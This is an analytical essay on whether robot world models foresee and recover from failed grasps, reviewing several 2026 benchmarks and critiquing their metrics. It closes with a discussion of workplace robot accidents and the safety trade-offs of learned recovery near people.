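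The recordings show two kinds of robot, as well as human hands, picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling drawers. Each lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, of which about 40% fail. A world model generates the whole run from the first image and all the recorded movements, with no further real images.

At the end of each attempt, a vision-language model checks the generated image against statements that are true of the real one, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". These are the average shares of statements the generated images satisfied on one of the robots, AgiBot's G2:

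| World model | First 30 seconds | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 56% | 42% |
| Ctrl-World | 51% | 38% |
| DreamDojo | 53% | 38% |
| Cosmos 3 | 53% | 33% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73% | 60% |

About 40% of attempts failed, so a model that showed a success every time would get roughly 60% of outcomes right. Four of the five models did worse than that even in the first 30 seconds, so besides showing success when an attempt fails, they must also get a fair number of successes wrong. The main results combine successful and failed attempts in one score, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the error is optimism.

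Lack of exposure to failure is again a poor explanation. Before the test, Duan and colleagues trained these models further on 1,779 runs with the same robot and tasks, and about a fifth of the attempts in those runs failed or were clumsy.

A second measure shows that the models predict the object's motion less accurately than the arm's. It scores how closely the arm and the object in the generated video follow their real paths, from 0 to 100. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Every model in the study had this gap, on every robot and with human hands.

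The gap is understandable because the model receives the arm's movements as input and only has to draw them, but it must work out the object's movement for itself. To foresee that the robot will miss a cup, the model has to get the cup's movement right. In one test run, the predicted arm stayed close to its real path, but the video showed a drawer still open after the real robot had closed it.

GE-Sim 2.0 is the strongest evidence against dismissing all of these models. It converts the robot's movements into a map of where the gripper will appear in the image, which may help it locate contacts. It also had an advantage on one of the two robots, because its underlying model had trained on an earlier robot from the same manufacturer. On the other robot, it matched Cosmos 3 at predicting outcomes in the first 30 seconds but trailed it over whole runs, 49% to 63%. Its weakest task was fruit picking,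 the one most like grasping a cup.

Khose, Zhang and colleagues compared five video world models and found that no single vision-language model reliably judged whether a task was completed, and that combining several didn't cancel their opposing biases. WorldOracle also uses a vision-language model as its judge, but reduces this risk by having the model answer questions about specific facts instead of overall success. Duan and colleagues also had 119 people compare pairs of predictions, and the people agreed with the benchmark's scores at least 88% of the time.

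### Plausible is not the same as true

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared world models on 100 ordinary robot runs and 100 failed ones. The existing models consistently predicted the failed runs less well, which the researchers attributed to training data that was mostly successes. That probably explains part of the gap, but the two sets came from different sources. The ordinary runs came from DROID, a dataset many of these models were trained on, so unfamiliar scenes in the failed runs could also explain some of it.

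The HF-WM model is designed to learn about failure without any recordings of it. Training alters the actions in successful runs, for instance by closing the gripper late, and the model generates several possible videos for each altered sequence. Two scores determine which videos training favors. One measures whether the arm in the video follows the altered actions. The other comes from a vision-language model with a checklist of physical mistakes, such as objects that float or pass through each other.

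With the physics score alone, the model learned to produce nearly motionless scenes, which break no physical laws, or plausible motion that contradicted the actions. Using both scores avoided these problems, but the gain was small. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real video fell from 15.0 to 14.4, whereas adding human video to the earlier training had cut it from 23.7 to 15.2.

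A more basic problem is that the checklist rewards plausibility. A video can show a cup rising between closed fingers when the real fingers would have closed a centimetre short, and nothing in it will look wrong. Only a real or simulated run can show which outcome is correct. CureWM includes such a run, but HF-WM does not.

HF-WM's predictions still reflected differences between robot policies. Tu and colleagues gave it the recorded actions of six policies, 90 runs each, and had GPT-5 judge whether the generated videos showed success. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.98 with the real ones. A model that showed every attempt succeeding would have given all six policies the same rate. But the correlation would be the same if every estimate were ten points too high, and a model can rank policies well while wrongly predicting many of the individual grasps that matter for recovery.

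### What a camera can't show

Some of these errors may come from the sensors more than from the training data, so recordings of more failures wouldn't necessarily fix them. 1X says the videos it generates for its NEO robot are sometimes "overly optimistic about task completion". The generated video may show a success when the real hand stops short of the object or goes past it. The company attributes this to poor depth estimates, which the model has to infer from a single camera view, and suggests adding depth measurements.

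Contact is even harder to see, because fingers wrapped around a cup hide the places where they touch it. A grip that is about to slip can look just like one that will hold. *DexTacWAM* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a WAM that predicts touch as well as images, using sensors in the ten fingertips of a two-handed robot. The model averaged 70.6% on six tasks, such as using tongs and passing an object from hand to hand, compared with 38.0% for the best of four alternatives.

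An ablation suggests that much of this came from predicting touch. When the researchers kept the fingertip signals but stopped training the model to predict them, the average score on four of the tasks fell from 74.7% to 26.6%. This is some of the better evidence that predicting contact helps a robot act. But the drop is so large that the reduced version may also have done worse because its video model never learned to interpret the touch signals. The scores also don't separate smooth runs from runs with a slip and a correction.

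Trouble with contact would fit the physical errors people find in video generators more generally. The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason* describes WorldReasonBench, a test from Tsinghua University with about 400 cases. A generator prompted to show an apple dropping from a branch may produce a beautiful clip in which the apple flies upwards or pops like a balloon. Commercial systems scored about twice as high as open ones on the main measure of reasoning.

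That difference matters because robotics teams mostly build on open models. Two of the six open systems in the test, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 and Wan 2.2, belong to the model families behind Pai and colleagues' policy and LingBot-VA. But the test also covers logic puzzles and social situations, and logic was the hardest category, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model predicts badly what will happen to a cup. 1X reports that training on robot data greatly reduced the physical errors in its own videos.

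### Noticing the miss instead of foreseeing it

Defenders of world action models can accept nearly all of this and still argue that it matters little. People seldom foresee missing a cup, but they see that their hand is empty and reach again. A robot that looks again every second or so could do the same, as LingBot-VA and DreamZero are meant to. In WorldOracle, the models get no new observations, so their errors build up for two minutes. GE-Sim 2.0's overall score was 86 for the first ten seconds and 63 for the full two minutes, but DreamZero predicts only 1.6 seconds at a time.

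The shorter horizon doesn't invalidate CureWM's findings, since those tests covered only 16 actions or 16 frames of video. But Xu and colleagues also report results that support the defenders. The released Cosmos Policy completed 98.7% of its simulated tasks even though its predicted values didn't distinguish success from failure. After CureWM training, its predictions were much better, but it completed 96.6% of tasks, about the same as a model trained for equally long without the new failures (96.8%).

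In RoboCasa, a simulated set of household tasks, one round of CureWM training made the model better at detecting failures in drawer and door tasks but worse at doing the tasks itself. Its successes fell from 28 to 25 out of 30 on opening a drawer and from 30 to 26 on closing a double door. An earlier round that focused on grasping had reduced them to 17 and 23. This is probably partly because Cosmos Policy learns actions and predictions together, so when it trains on a failed run, it also learns to produce the actions that failed. When those actions were left out of training, it succeeded 30 times out of 30 on the door task but only 20 on the drawer.

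A policy can evidently finish ordinary tasks without foreseeing failure. Fast-WAM is another example. It generates no video while the robot moves, but on familiar simulated tasks it did about as well as versions that do. Policies rarely fail at these tasks, so the results don't show whether foresight would help after a miss.

The reply holds up reasonably well, but accepting it means giving up part of the original claim. A VLA also observes the scene again after a missed grasp, so if noticing the miss is enough to prompt another try, a regrasp is no evidence that the robot foresaw anything. Any advantage WAMs have would then come from what the network learns about images from video training. This fits the Fast-WAM result, where performance on towel folding collapsed when the developers removed the video-prediction objective. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that prediction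 matters while the robot is moving. In it, acting on a generated future made a very large difference in unfamiliar places, although that future only had to be roughly right.

A policy can also fail to detect a missed grasp while receiving new images, as the one in *LIBERO-Recover* did when it carried its empty gripper to the plate. Some other failures can't be prevented once they are detected. If the gripper is about to knock the cup off the table, the next image a reactive policy receives will show the cup on the floor, so only a model that predicted the collision could have stopped the arm.

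None of these studies directly tests whether a model detects a missed grasp. They start each prediction before the failure, but the defenders' reply depends on what a model predicts afterward. A direct test would give a WAM the original instruction and real images from just after a missed grasp, then check whether the gripper in its prediction goes back for the cup or carries a cup it never grasped to the shelf. The test wouldn't need many new recordings, because Xu and colleagues' failed runs already include images of the scene after the failure.

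## How often robots recover in controlled comparisons

A policy that can't foresee a missed grasp might still try again, so researchers need to count how often robots recover. The largest count so far is *LIBERO-Recover*, a preprint Liu and colleagues released in September 2026. The two world action models it tested, which are policies built on video models, recovered less often than the four VLAs. But the comparison has enough flaws that the result is better evidence about those two policies than about prediction in general.

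### Replaying 2,178 failures

Liu and colleagues had several policies attempt 130 simulated tabletop tasks and collected the failures. A vision-language model located each failure in the video, and the researchers retrieved the simulator's state from that moment. This gave 2,178 scenarios across the four levels, from a simple retry to clearing the environment. The researchers tested every policy on the same scenarios, so none could score well just because its own failures were easier to recover from.

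Each policy made ten attempts per scenario, five with the gripper open at the start and five with it closed. Objects started up to 2 cm from their saved positions, and each attempt could last up to 26 seconds. In the standard test, the policies had no record of what had gone wrong.

OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs, completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks but only 20.8% of these scenarios. On simple retries in the Object suite, where the robot puts various items in a basket, π0 succeeded 56.4% of the time. The two world-model policies, Wan2-Policy and Cosmos-Predict2-Policy, managed 9.3% and 10.8%. (The second is a different system from the Cosmos Policy in Xu and colleagues' foresight tests.)

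Liu and colleagues report results separately for four suites of tasks. Weighting the suites equally gives these average recovery rates:

| Policy | Level 1: retry | Level 2: adapted action | Level 3: restoring the object | Level 4: clearing the environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| π0 | 47% | 24% | 14% | 4% |
| π0-FAST | 40% | 23% | 16% | 4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 30% | 26% | 15% | 1% |
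| Wan2-Policy | 18% | 16% | 13% | 4% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-Policy | 15% | 15% | 10% | 0% |

The world-model policies trail most at level 1, by about 25 percentage points, but success at that level is the weakest evidence of understanding. At level 3 they trail by only about 4 points. They still have no clear advantage at the levels where understanding the scene should help most.

Every policy did poorly at level 4. All six scored zero in LIBERO-100, the suite with the most tasks. The highest level-4 result in any suite was Wan2-Policy's 12.4% in Spatial, where the robot moves a bowl from various positions. The same policy scored only 3.6% at level 2 in that suite, so the higher result may not be a sign of physical reasoning. Liu and colleagues also warn that there are fewer scenarios at the higher levels, so these percentages may be based on small numbers.

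### Problems with the numbers

Seven of π0's 16 results match OpenVLA-OFT's to a tenth of a percentage point. Every policy scored zero on one of the seven, but the other six matches seem unlikely to be coincidence, and Liu and colleagues don't explain them. A copying error in the table may have caused them, in which case at least one of the two rows is unreliable. The gap at level 1 doesn't depend on these rows, however, because π0-FAST is also far ahead of both world-model policies there.

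It is also unclear how many of the scenarios begin after a failure is complete. In a separate analysis, Liu and colleagues divide runs into the periods before, during and after the failure. On LIBERO-100, the six policies averaged 26.2% success before the failure and 0.3% after it, so none of them could have exceeded 1.8% after it. Yet OpenVLA-OFT's overall recovery rate on the same suite is 19.3%. Unless the two analyses measure success differently, most of its recoveries must have started before the failure was complete. The overall recovery rates would then overstate how well these policies recover from completed failures.

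The 26.2% is also surprisingly low, since OpenVLA-OFT completes 94.5% of ordinary LIBERO-100 tasks and GR00T N1.5 completes 76%. The likely reason is that these states come from runs that went on to fail, so they are harder than usual even before anything goes wrong. Comparing 97.1% with 20.8% exaggerates how much the failure itself lowers the success rate, because it also compares ordinary scenes with difficult ones.

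### Whether this was a fair test of prediction

To make the comparison fairer, Liu and colleagues trained all six policies on the same demonstrations and used the same software. Their π0 is a rebuild based on Qwen3-VL, a general image-and-text model, so its score is weak evidence of how well the version that Physical Intelligence trained on its own robot data would perform.

The amount of training still differed. The two world-model policies processed eight examples at a time on each processor, compared with 16 for the VLAs, and the number of training steps ranged from 30,000 to 100,000. If every policy trained on the same number of processors, π0 processed four times as many examples as Cosmos-Predict2-Policy. The difference in training can't explain the whole gap, because Wan2-Policy would have processed as many examples as GR00T N1.5 and π0-FAST, yet it recovered less often than either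 at levels 1 to 3. Wan2-Policy wasn't generally weak, since it beat GR00T N1.5 by 14.4 points on ordinary LIBERO-100 tasks, but it scored 5 points lower than GR00T N1.5 after failures.

The policies may also have had different inputs. An appendix table lists joint and gripper readings as an input for the VLAs but not for the world-model policies, although according to the text all six policies received them. Without these readings, a policy has to infer from the image that its gripper is closed, which could hurt its performance in the half of the attempts that start that way. But the readings can also make a policy more likely to continue as if its grasp had succeeded, so leaving them out might help.

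A more serious problem is that these two policies may not predict future scenes. Wan2-Policy computes its actions from the internal features of a video model, and Liu and colleagues don't describe either policy as generating a future scene before it acts. The training penalties they list cover copying actions and matching images to text, but not predicting video. Both omissions hurt policies in the earlier experiments with Fast-WAM and iWAM. So *LIBERO-Recover* may show only that a pretrained video model doesn't give a policy good recovery by itself.

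### A consistency score that rewards failure

Liu and colleagues report one result in favour of world models. They find that the two world-model policies recover more consistently than the VLAs, with scores of 0.88 for Cosmos-Predict2-Policy and 0.87 for Wan2-Policy. They suggest that learning how actions change a scene may help a policy adapt to unexpected states. The score is

consistency = 1 − standard deviation of the recovery rates on different tasks

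A policy that never recovers has a rate of zero on every task. Its standard deviation is zero, so its consistency is a perfect 1. Three made-up policies on four tasks show the problem:

| Recovery rates on the four tasks | Average | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 20% | 5% | 0.91 |
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 50% | 0.78 |

The third policy scores worst, even though it is the only useful one. The world-model policies rarely recover, so their recovery rates have little room to vary. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy's consistency of 0.88 means that its recovery rates had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. That is larger than its average recovery rate of about 10% across the 16 combinations of suite and level, so it isn't consistent relative to how often it recovers.

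Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a policy that fails at nearly everything can score well on consistency, and say that consistency should be read together with the recovery rate. When the two are considered together, the result does not support the idea that world models make recovery more reliable.

### What raised the recovery rate

Shorter action chunks improved recovery most clearly. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of actions a policy carried out before using a new image from 4 to 32, recovery fell in all four suites. At four actions per chunk, the robot uses a new image every 0.2 seconds. This fits the view that noticing a miss quickly matters more than foreseeing it. The change is also simple, because the researchers altered only how much of each chunk the robot carried out.

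Giving policies images from earlier in the run seems to have added little beyond recovery training. With both, OpenVLA-OFT's rate rose from 20.8% to 26.8%, and GR00T N1.5's from 17.8% to 18.9%. The paper describes these images inconsistently, as the task's first image in the main text and as the eight images before the current one in the appendix.

Recovery training by itself raised OpenVLA-OFT's reported average from 20.8% to 25.4%, but the actual gain may be smaller. OpenVLA-OFT's starting results on the four suites average 23.0%, not 20.8%, though the paper's other averages match its suite results. If 23.0% is correct, recovery training added 2.4 points instead of 4.6, and recovery training with earlier images added 3.8 instead of 6.

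After recovery training, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%, and GR00T N1.5's rose from 86.5% to 87.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the learned recovery skills don't transfer to failures during normal work, but this test could hardly have detected a transfer. OpenVLA-OFT failed in only 2.9% of ordinary runs. If training had let it recover from an extra 4.6% of those failures, its success rate would have risen by only 0.029 × 0.046, or about 0.13 percentage points. For GR00T N1.5, the same calculation gives about half a point, close to the observed rise. To test for transfer, they would have to count the failures during ordinary runs and how many of them the robot recovered from.

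### Counts from a real arm

Real robots, especially cheap ones, have loose joints, delays and imprecise motors. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) counted recoveries on an inexpensive open-source arm. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks: moving a pen, putting a pen in a holder, packing snacks into a box and sorting blocks by colour. Each policy then attempted each task 20 times.

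| Policy | Runs completed | Chances to recover | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 of 80 | 26 | 8 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 41 of 80 | 39 | 8 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 27 of 80 | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 26 of 80 | 31 | 1 | 3.2% |

The samples are too small to rank π0.5 above Wall-X, since the ten-point difference is less than one standard error. There is stronger evidence that these two, taken together, recover more often than ACT and SmolVLA. π0.5 and Wall-X recovered in 16 of 65 chances, while ACT and SmolVLA recovered in 3 of 62.

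The task mattered as much as the policy. In colour sorting, the four policies recovered in only 1 of 39 cases. In packing, π0.5 recovered in 6 of 12 cases and Wall-X in 5 of 17, while ACT and SmolVLA recovered in none of 33. If each recovery came from a different completed run, then 11 of the 17 boxes that π0.5 and Wall-X packed involved a recovery, which would account for much of their success on this task.

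It isn't clear which failures Yu and Qiu counted as chances to recover. Their definition includes any failure during a run, but they recorded only seven chances for ACT in colour sorting, where it failed all 20 runs. Someone must have judged which failures qualified, and a stricter or looser standard could change the recovery rates considerably.

ACT learns only from a task's own demonstrations, whereas the other three policies were pretrained on other data. Pretraining may therefore explain π0.5's recoveries, although it did little for SmolVLA. Prediction is an unlikely explanation because none of the four is a world action model. Evidently, a robot can recover from a fair share of its failures without being built to predict the future. The study doesn't show whether a world action model would have done better on the same arm.

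Retrying alone can also produce large gains. In *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026), the success rate of a policy with no world model rose from 47.0% to 59.1% in simulation, apparently just from retrying, and reached 63.4% when the policy also learned from its failed attempts.

### No comparison yet isolates prediction

World action models have beaten VLAs in several direct comparisons of ordinary task performance. In *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce a world action model, LingBot-VA 2.0, and compare it with the VLA π0.5. They report that LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeded more often and made more progress on four real-robot tasks, with 20 demonstrations of each. On RoboTwin, the simulated two-armed tasks, LingBot-VA 2.0 averaged 93.6% and π0.5 averaged 79.8%.

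But LingBot-VA 2.0 and π0.5 also differed in their earlier training. LingBot-VA 2.0 had trained on web-scale video, thousands of hours of robot recordings and thousands of hours of first-person human footage labelled with hand positions. Its advantage could come from prediction, the extra data or the many other changes to the model's design. Higher success also doesn't show that the robot recovered more often.

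The same problems affect the other comparisons, including the earlier ones with DreamZero, Fast-WAM and iWAM:

| Comparison | Training on robot data | Starting model | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Recover* | Same demonstrations, different amounts of training | Different | Recovery |
| DreamZero and VLAs trained on its robot data | Same | Different | Task progress |
| LingBot-VA 2.0 and π0.5 | Different before the final demonstrations | Different | Success and progress |
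| Fast-WAM with and without video prediction in training | Same | Same | Success |
| iWAM with and without a generated future | Same | Same | Success |

None of these studies isolates the effect of prediction on recovery, which would require keeping the first two columns the same and measuring recovery in the last. The two that match the training most closely favour prediction, which is some reason to expect an advantage after failures too. But of these comparisons, only *LIBERO-Recover* and the SO-101 study counted recoveries across different policies, and neither shows an advantage for prediction.

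### When the record of a failure gets in the way

Researchers can avoid unmatched training by changing one thing inside a single WAM. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with LingBot-VA, which keeps a record of real images and its own actions. In one example, the robot reaches for a microwave handle and misses. The new camera image shows the miss, but the record also contains the start of a pulling movement, so the robot keeps pulling at nothing and then wavers in front of the closed door.

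Their method, FARE, edits this record without retraining the policy. A separate model estimates whether each chunk of movement has brought the task closer to completion. FARE intervenes when progress has stalled for two or three chunks, unless the arm is mid-grasp. It then finds an earlier moment that looked like the present one and from which the task was still advancing. This gives three options: keep the whole record, keep only the part up to that moment, or use no record.

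LingBot-VA predicts what would follow from each version, and FARE scores the predictions:

score = predicted progress − 2 × mismatch with the current image − a penalty of up to 0.1 for barely moving

In one simulated run, the full record scored 0.25, an empty record 0.33 and a shortened record 0.50. The robot continued from the shortened record and completed the task.

On RoboTwin, FARE raised the success rate from 91.5% to 93.2% in the easier setting and from 90.2% to 92.4% in the harder one. Failures fell by about a fifth in each, so FARE rescued roughly one failing run in five if it caused no new failures. These gains call for some caution because they are close to the difference between two measurements of the same baseline, LingBot-VA. Zhang and colleagues list it at 92.9% and 91.6%, in each case 1.4 points above what Li and colleagues measured. On a real two-armed robot, success rose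 from 43 to 50 out of 60 runs, a difference of about one and a half standard errors.

When FARE could only erase the whole record, not shorten it, it produced 1 point of the 1.7-point gain in the easier setting. This suggests that LingBot-VA often recovers better without a record of its failed attempt, the opposite of what we would expect if it learned from its mistakes.

When Li and colleagues skipped the scoring and always edited the record after a stall, the success rate was 91.2%, no better than with no intervention. The predictions therefore seem to contain useful information about which version of the record to act on, but the policy didn't use it on its own. A separate model had to detect the stall and judge the predicted images.

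### Predictions made before and after the failure

*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions that one policy made before and after a failure. The policy, UD-VLA, is a WAM despite its name. Normally, if someone moves the cup, UD-VLA generates a new future image from the changed scene and acts towards it.

In the B2FF method, the policy generates a series of 12 images of how the task should unfold before the robot moves. After a failure, a small selector network picks one of up to five images from around the current stage of the task. The policy then generates actions to move from the real current scene towards the one in that image. The policy's weights stay the same throughout.

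The researchers tested this on LIBERO tasks in which they shifted the gripper, shifted the object or laid the object on its side, usually around the moment of the grasp. UD-VLA completed 56.3% of the tasks when it generated a new future after the failure, and 74.0% when it used an image it had generated beforehand. A second breakdown in the paper gives a gain of only 12.3 points, and the researchers don't explain the difference. With real images from earlier in the run instead of generated ones, UD-VLA completed 62.3%, so a familiar-looking target wasn't enough by itself to produce the full gain.

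This is good evidence that a predicted image can guide a robot's recovery. It also weakens the claim that recovery is just doing the task from an unusual starting point. If UD-VLA could predict equally well from any scene, an image generated before the disturbance should have had no advantage over one that accounted for it.

But some of the gain comes from deliberate training. Shin and colleagues trained the selector on simulated failures, trying each candidate image and recording whether the robot then succeeded. It chose better than simple rules did, such as always using the next image or the most similar one. When the policy itself was trained on the same recovery attempts, its success rate after failures on one suite fell from 52.5% to between 25.0% and 48.3%, depending on the training method, and it also got worse at ordinary tasks.

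On a real robot, B2FF succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials with a shifted gripper or object, after the selector had trained on 35 sets of real recovery attempts. Without that extra training, it succeeded in 55.6%.

The 74.0% success rate in simulation also depended on the researchers telling the system when the failure had happened. When the system had to work out the timing from the robot's own joint and gripper readings, the success rate was 64.4%, and more than half of the improvement was lost.

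## The safety arguments for and against relying on learned recovery near people

The best policies in *LIBERO-Recover* recovered from even the simplest failures only about half the time. Whether that is good enough depends on what people rely on the robot for.

A warehouse operator may rely on recovery to keep work going. If the robot misses a cup and can't recover, it stops, and the operator loses a few minutes while someone fixes the problem. A care home might rely on recovery to prevent injuries. If a cup of hot tea slips while a robot is passing it to someone, the robot's next movement may be all that keeps the tea off the person's lap. A robot that recovers half the time would spare the warehouse half of its interruptions, but half of the slips in the care home could still end in a scald.

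Relying on learned recovery to keep a robot working is easy to confuse with relying on it to protect people, because keeping the robot working can also protect people. When a robot recovers from a failure by itself, nobody has to walk up to it and help. Much of the safety case for learned recovery depends on people having to approach the robot less often.

### Accidents while people clear faults

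Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences, so people are usually out of reach until a part jams and someone has to go in to free it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during programming, maintenance, repair or testing rather than normal operation. Patrick Davison, who directed standards for a robotics trade body, makes a stronger claim in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*: "It's very unlikely for serious injuries to happen during production." The industry has an interest in that message, but data from outside it mostly support the claim.

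Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. The descriptions of 24 mention maintenance, and 17 of those give its type. In 12 of the 17, the task was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Layne also describes a separate investigation of a worker who was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed them.

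Injuries in South Korea follow a similar pattern. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined 369 robot accidents and found that 43% happened during maintenance. Another 46% happened while the robot was operating, typically when someone was doing an abnormal job, such as removing foreign matter without stopping the robot properly.

Even if learned recovery had removed the need for every fault-clearing job that Layne identified, it could have prevented at most 12 of the 41 deaths, or 19 if the seven maintenance deaths of unstated type also involved clearing faults. The true number would be lower, since a robot can't clean its own sensor by grasping again. The studies also count only visits in which someone was harmed. Nobody can work out the risk of a single visit without knowing how often people cleared a fault unharmed.

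Workers' compensation claims from Ohio complicate the argument because they suggest that many people get hurt while working beside a robot, without entering a fenced area to fix it. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) counted 1,076 claims and classed 75.7% as involving robotic arms for collaborative applications in a shared workspace. That category seems broad, because it includes assembly, material handling and welding, which conventional arms also do, but even a much smaller share would still be many injuries.

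Most of these injuries were fairly minor. About 85% of the claims were for medical care alone or at most a week off work, and about a fifth came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts. But *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 severe US accidents between 2015 and 2022. Those involving stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso.

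Learned recovery can spare people from entering a robot's workspace to clear faults, but this safety argument is strongest for fenced robots. If someone already works beside the robot, a retry doesn't keep them out of its workspace, and it adds another movement near them.

### When a retry is safer than a call for help

An invented example shows what the argument requires. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 grasps a day and misses 5% of them. If it never retries, it calls for help 50 times. If it retries once after each miss and 80% of the retries work, only 10 calls remain. But the robot has also made 50 extra movements, each with some chance of hurting someone. Let *h* be the risk of injury each time a person goes in to help, and *r* the risk each time the robot retries:

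daily risk without retries = 50*h*

daily risk with retries = 50*r* + 10*h*

Retrying is safer only if 50*r* is less than 40*h*, so *r* must be below 0.8*h*. The 0.8 is the share of retries that work, so a less capable robot needs safer retries. At the 31% recovery rate that π0.5 achieved on the SO-101 arm, *r* would have to be below 0.31*h*. A second retry would have to be even safer, because the misses left after the first are mostly hard cases. If only 20% of second retries worked, their limit would be 0.2*h*.

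In a fenced cell with nobody inside, *r* is close to zero and retrying is clearly better. The comparison is much closer when people work within the robot's reach.

The operator can also lower *h*. If workers always lock off the power before they go in, *h* falls, and the limit on *r* falls with it. If someone can free the arm remotely, *h* is almost zero, and a retry would have to be almost free of risk to be the safer choice. An operator who wants to protect people should therefore compare learned recovery with better shutdown procedures and remote help, not only with the way workers clear faults today.

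But learned recovery could make the remaining visits safer as well as rarer, because workers would have less reason to skip full shutdowns. If each shutdown takes five minutes, 50 calls a day require more than four hours of shutdowns, and a worker under that much pressure may well skip some. With 10 calls a day, the shutdowns would take 50 minutes. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including going into dangerous places. The remaining visits could also become more dangerous, because they would be for the worst jams and workers would have less practice. The accident studies don't measure *r* or *h*, so for now an operator has to estimate both.

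### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that calls for help must also be harmless while it waits. An arm that has missed a cup is harmless, but a robot that stops while carrying a hot pan may leave it hanging over the edge of a stove, and one that stops while lifting a patient may leave them half out of bed. A humanoid needs to keep moving its legs to balance, so it can fall on someone if it loses power.

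In such cases the robot has to do something, and people's safety depends on what it does. Engineers can often choose a safe ending in advance, such as putting the pan down on the nearest clear surface, lowering the patient slowly, or kneeling. They can then test that movement many times, which they can't do with a movement that the policy generates during the failure. The need to act therefore doesn't by itself favour learned recovery.

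Prepared endings have limits too. Setting a pan down works if the gripper holds the pan as expected, but if the handle has rotated and hot oil is running towards the rim, the prepared movement could make things worse. No fixed list will cover every such state. The most natural response is to deliberately train and test the robot on slipping pans. A recovery that emerged without such training might also work, but nobody would know how often without testing it on slipping pans too.

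### Declining a harmful action

A robot that predicts the consequences of its actions could in principle detect that a movement would make its elbow hit someone, and not make that movement. Current world models are a weak basis for this, because they often predict success for actions that fail. Even a model that predicts when the robot will drop a cup may not predict when it will bruise someone's arm.

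Recognising that an instruction is dangerous is a related ability. In *LIBERO-Safety*, a simulated test of robot safety, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models an image of a scene and a hazardous instruction, and asked whether the action was safe. These models reason about robot tasks but don't control an arm.

| Type of instruction | RoboBrain2.0 refused | RynnBrain-CoP refused |
|---|---|---|
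| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Breaks physical common sense | 40% | 72% |
| Subtle trap that depends on the scene | 20% | 36% |

Each figure comes from only 50 answers. The score also counts only hazardous instructions, so a model that refused everything would get 100%. Even so, a robot that relied on either model would attempt most of the instructions with subtle hazards.

Defenders can answer that a veto doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. If it can only prevent movements, and stopping is safe, then people are no worse off when it misses a hazard than they would be without it. This seems right, provided that nobody removes a fence or sensor because they trust the robot to foresee harm.

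### Movements nobody specified

The main argument against relying on learned recovery near people is that no person chose the movement the robot makes to recover. The robot also makes that movement just after something has gone wrong, when its predictions tend to be least accurate.

Generalist has a commercial interest in improvisation, yet it calls such behaviour "at times a liability" as well as a strength, because success depends partly on what the robot should not do. Its examples of behaviour that emerged in GEN-1 include shaking a bag to settle an object inside it and reaching for falling objects. Reaching for a falling box of screws may be helpful in an empty cell, but if a worker grabs for the same box, the robot's hand could hit the worker's at speed.

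*What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, written by a student, argues more generally that if helpful retries can emerge without anyone predicting them, so can harmful behaviour. A developer therefore can't use a list of what a robot was taught to infer what it will do after a failure, though this doesn't show that harmful behaviour is likely.

The student's robot also shows how a change that improves performance can make a robot less responsive to people. When it carried out 50 actions before planning again, its success on navigation tasks rose from roughly 30% to 100%, but it moved for about two seconds at a time without using a new image. A child walking at one metre per second would cover two metres in that time. The trade-off isn't universal, since carrying out fewer actions before planning again improved recovery in *LIBERO-Recover*.

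Nobody specifies a learned policy's ordinary movements or its recoveries, but the ordinary movements get far more testing. In the invented warehouse, a day of testing produces 950 successful grasps and 50 misses. If one miss in 50 leaves the cup on its side, the testers will see how the robot handles a fallen cup about once a day.

Drawing on experience as a hardware executive at an agricultural robotics company, Jayaraj (2026) warns in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that recovery movements can put a robot into states its calibration didn't account for, and that a recovery may make the next cycle go worse. For example, a robot might free a jammed cup by twisting it but knock its gripper slightly out of line, so that it reaches for the next cup less accurately. Jayaraj gives no figures for how often this happens.

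The best reply is that engineers can limit a movement without specifying it. They can cap the arm's speed and force or keep the arm inside a fixed region, whatever the policy outputs. Jayaraj notes that in industrial systems, a safety layer already defines what the learned part may do when the model is uncertain. How far such limits can go depends on safety rules and engineering, not on whether the robot understands the objects it handles.

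### When a hand moved the cup

A robot may miss a cup because a person moved it. If the robot then reaches for the cup again, it reaches towards the person's hand.

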